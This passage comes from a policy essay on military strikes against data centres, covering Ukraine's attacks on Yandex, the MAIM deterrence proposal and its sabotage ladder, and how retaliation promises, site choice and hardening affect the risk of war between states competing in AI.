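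The low staffing of data centres may even make retaliation easier. If few people work in the victim's AI facilities, few are likely to work in the attacker's. A government that wants to retaliate in kind would therefore have targets it could destroy while killing hardly anyone, like the empty radar site in the worked example. A president considering such a strike might never receive a casualty forecast as high as the one Trump heard in June 2019.

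### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex

In early October 2026, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, describes the attack as retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukraine's own data centres. Hall (2026), in *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*, treats the attacks in Ukraine, Russia and the Gulf as a new front in war.

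On Martin's account, Ukraine responded to the loss of data centres by attacking data centres, so it evidently considered such losses serious enough to answer. This is better evidence than the strikes on Amazon, because the choice of target shows what Ukraine was responding to. After the Amazon strikes, nobody could distinguish an American reprisal from the bombing already under way.

But Ukraine and Russia had been at war for more than four years, so striking three more targets added little risk of escalation. Yandex provides cloud services to many parts of Russian society, and Ukraine might eventually have attacked it anyway. The case shows that a state at war may retaliate for lost data centres, but it is much weaker evidence that a state at peace would start a war over one.

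### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The peacetime question matters most for a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that no great power would let a rival be the only one to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. They argued that a country that saw a rival getting close would sabotage the project, and that if each country expected this, none would dare to race ahead.

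The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls Mutual Assured Destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. But a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM a state threatens to act before its rival has attacked anyone, because of what the rival is building.

*Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, describes the ladder on which Hendrycks and his co-authors arranged the possible acts of sabotage. It starts with covert sabotage, then rises to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on AI facilities, and finally wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI. A state would start low to give its rival a chance to back down, and because the milder methods might be enough.

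The ladder ranks actions by more than the number of deaths. This is clearest in a version by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* puts the repeated assassination of leading AI researchers below conventional missile strikes on data centres. Ranking by deaths could well reverse that order, since a missile might hit an almost empty building. Delaney seems to think that openly bombing another country's territory is worse than secretly killing several of its citizens.

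MAIM's designers try to keep deaths low. They advise building data centres away from cities, and Delaney argues that a state could then sabotage a remote site with less loss of life and less risk of escalation. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, ask whether a state could show in advance that its strikes would hit only data centres and spare population centres. These ideas assume only that fewer deaths make retaliation less likely, not that the victim will do nothing.

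### Would the victim back down?

MAIM works only if the state whose project is attacked or threatened gives way. Delaney treats this as one of three conditions and gives a rough probability for each. In his example, the United States leads in AI and China is the saboteur.

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence: about 70 percent.
- China then delays American AI development by at least six months through sabotage: about 60 percent.
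- The United States then backs down because it does not want to risk a world war: about 60 percent.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 percent. These are one analyst's guesses. The second condition covers cyberattacks as well as missiles, so the chance that the United States would accept a missile strike could be well below 60 percent. Delaney writes that China may reasonably expect "fierce retaliation", above all for physical strikes on American soil. He adds that AI facilities are so closely tied to economic and military power that an attack might look more aggressive than the attacker intended.

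Wildeford and Delaney make the same doubt their main objection to MAIM's credibility in an earlier essay, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. They argue that the threat of retaliation could itself deter the sabotage. They point to the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which they read as warning that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. As they describe it, the warning depended on damage rather than deaths. If China must weigh the risk of nuclear retaliation before launching a cyberattack, it has more to fear from launching a missile.

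RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) give another reason to doubt that the threatened state would back down. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, they argue that a state that stops its project loses about as much as one whose rival destroys it. On that reasoning, the state may as well carry on and see whether the attack comes. It could still prefer to stop, since a halted project keeps its buildings, chips and staff, but these matter little to a government that believes it is giving up first place for good.

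Sabotage may also fail to stop AI development. The MIRI essay argues that physical attacks would struggle to reach enough of a country's computers and would mostly cause delay. A state that wanted more than delay would have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, and attacking those would kill more people. So even if the first strike killed nobody, the strategy could push the attacker towards deadlier ones. Abecassis also reports that in two tabletop exercises, the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. That fits the restraint Iran showed after secret attacks. However, he calls the sample limited, and the players faced no real losses.

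Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that critics are judging MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence. They write that "MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation" because a state disrupts a project when it feels threatened, not in response to an attack. This is a fair reply to the objection that the saboteur lacks a guaranteed second strike, but it does not settle what the victim would do next, which is the question a casualty threshold addresses.

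Their second reply does address the victim. They argue that a bid for superintelligence is itself an aggressive act, that threatening sabotage can be a proportionate defence, and that norms will shift as governments see what is at stake. If both sides came to think this way, the victim might regard the strike as a penalty it had risked and feel less need to avenge it, which would lower R. But norms have not shifted yet. Barnett and Scher call the destruction of data centres a "dramatic escalation" from current relations between the United States and China, and note that past sabotage mostly happened in wartime. The law also favours the victim for now, because destroying a building worth billions of dollars with a missile is very probably an armed attack, while training a model is not.

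Hendrycks and Khoja also defend vague red lines. They observe that no rival has knocked out the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though Washington has never said exactly how much damage would bring a nuclear response. The example supports their case that an unclear line can deter. It also counts against the idea that attacks on machines are safe, because it depends on rivals believing a threat of enormous retaliation for damaged infrastructure. Rivals may also have held back for other reasons, such as fear of ordinary retaliation or lack of motive.

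CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends that the United States run a scenario exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing human-level AI. The exercise would be more useful if it also put a team in China's place and varied the number of dead, as Lin-Greenberg did when he compared the loss of a drone with the loss of a crew of four. No one in his games or the surveys was asked to respond to a missile strike on an AI facility in their own country.

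### Warnings, staff and promises

Before an attack, both sides can try to change how it will be seen. An attacker can tell staff to leave, as Iran's Revolutionary Guard told employees of American technology firms to do in 2026. A data centre cannot move, so a warning would save much less equipment than Iran's warning did at Al Udeid, where the Americans moved their aircraft away. Whether a warning would lead the attacked country to show restraint is unclear, because Lin-Greenberg's surveys did not cover evacuated buildings.

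The owner's government could do the opposite and keep people there. Soldiers guarding a campus, or engineers from several allied countries working inside it, would act as a tripwire, though the experiments suggest a weak one. Keeping people there also appears to conflict with the law. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026), a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute, cites the duty of states to take "all feasible precautions" to protect civilians under their control. A government that kept cleaners and technicians in a likely target so that their deaths would make retaliation more likely would be exposing them to danger instead of protecting them. The commentary adds that staff who take a direct part in hostilities may lose their protection from attack, which could make their deaths easier for an attacker to defend.

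A government can also promise to retaliate for attacks on property, even if no one dies. Emily Harding proposed this in March 2026, soon after the first strikes on Amazon, in *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. She wants American deterrence to protect data as well as "life and health". The United States would announce that it regards an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the country, without naming the companies. It would then respond to the first test of the policy with "decisive force".

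Harding wants to raise R in the inequality. Ignoring an attack is more damaging once a president has made such a promise in public. The policy would also close what Schelling called a loophole, because a rival could no longer assume that an empty building was a safe target. In that respect it might be better than Pompeo's one-death warning of 2019.

A promise to retaliate for attacks on AI facilities is hard to make believable, as is any threat to retaliate for machines. It is most believable against a weak opponent such as a militia and least believable against China, which could do the most damage. Leaving the list of companies vague allows a president to stay out, as Harding intends, but a rival can see that too. If a nuclear power were the first to test the promise, the president would have to choose between launching a very dangerous strike and breaking the promise. A policy that left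 the form of the response open would be easier to keep.

Harding's less dramatic suggestions may be more effective. She suggests that the government share intelligence with companies sooner and consider acting as a backup insurer for acts of war. Insurance would not restore a destroyed training run, but a company that expects compensation has less reason to press for military action. It also has less reason to pay for its own protection (moral hazard), so the government would have to attach conditions to the coverage.

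### Data centres in neutral countries

A military can run its software on computers thousands of kilometres from the fighting. UNIDIR warns that one side's military computing may be spread across neutral states, and that its enemy might then feel compelled to strike there. A missile that destroys an empty data centre in a neutral country extends the war to that country's territory, even if nobody is killed and nobody retaliates.

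A strike on a data centre used by a military also involves more governments, and they may not share a casualty threshold for retaliation. The host state, the company's home state, or the state whose military lost the use of the servers might respond.

Vogt and Kollars point to Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, where American, Chinese and other firms have built many data centres. They find it hard to imagine China attacking Malaysia directly, and expect that in a regional war it would be more likely to use diplomatic pressure to deny American firms access to their own computers. A government that can get a data centre shut down by pressuring the host country does not need to risk a strike that could kill enough people to provoke retaliation.

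### Safer sites and more attacks

Moving data centres away from cities would save lives if an attack came. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, stress that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine how much danger civilians face in a war. According to the Modern War Institute article, developers already plan to put 67 percent of new American facilities in rural areas, for cheaper energy.

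The objection to remote siting is moral hazard, since a site that makes retaliation less likely also makes an attack more tempting. Delaney acknowledges this. He lists remote siting among the policies for people who want MAIM to work, because it reduces the consequences of sabotage. For people who would rather the United States race ahead, he lists hardened data centres and a credible promise of severe retaliation.

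The seriousness of the objection depends on whether one counts direct deaths or the risk of war. Suppose that a strike near a city would kill 40 people and carry a 30 percent chance of war, while a strike on a remote site would kill 4 and carry a 20 percent chance. With remote siting, attacks would have to become ten times as frequent to cause as many direct deaths as before, but only one and a half times as frequent to create the same risk of war, and a war would kill far more people than either strike. These figures are invented, but the gap between the two answers does not depend on the exact values. Remote siting is a good way to protect the people who work in or live near a data centre, but it is much less certain to prevent a war.

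A government could instead make each site less worth attacking. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls for the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to withstand an attack. Mazarr recommends dispersing, hiding and hardening the industry, and formally promising not to strike China's. If greater resilience lowered V for the loss of one campus from 12 to 4, the total in the worked example would fall from 14 to 6, and the state could hold back without relying on a casualty count. An attacker would also gain less, so restraint would invite attack less than it does with remote siting.

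Supporters of MAIM think hardening AI projects can be dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation, because a project that nobody can see into or stop is the most likely to cause panic. Delaney similarly argues that a worried state is less likely to turn to missiles if cyberattacks still work. Mazarr responds that AI will advance gradually and unevenly, so no single moment will frighten a rival into attacking. If he is right, hardening is safer. But if a sudden leap is possible, a country that has protected its data centres against every mild form of sabotage may force a frightened rival to choose between accepting defeat and using much more force.
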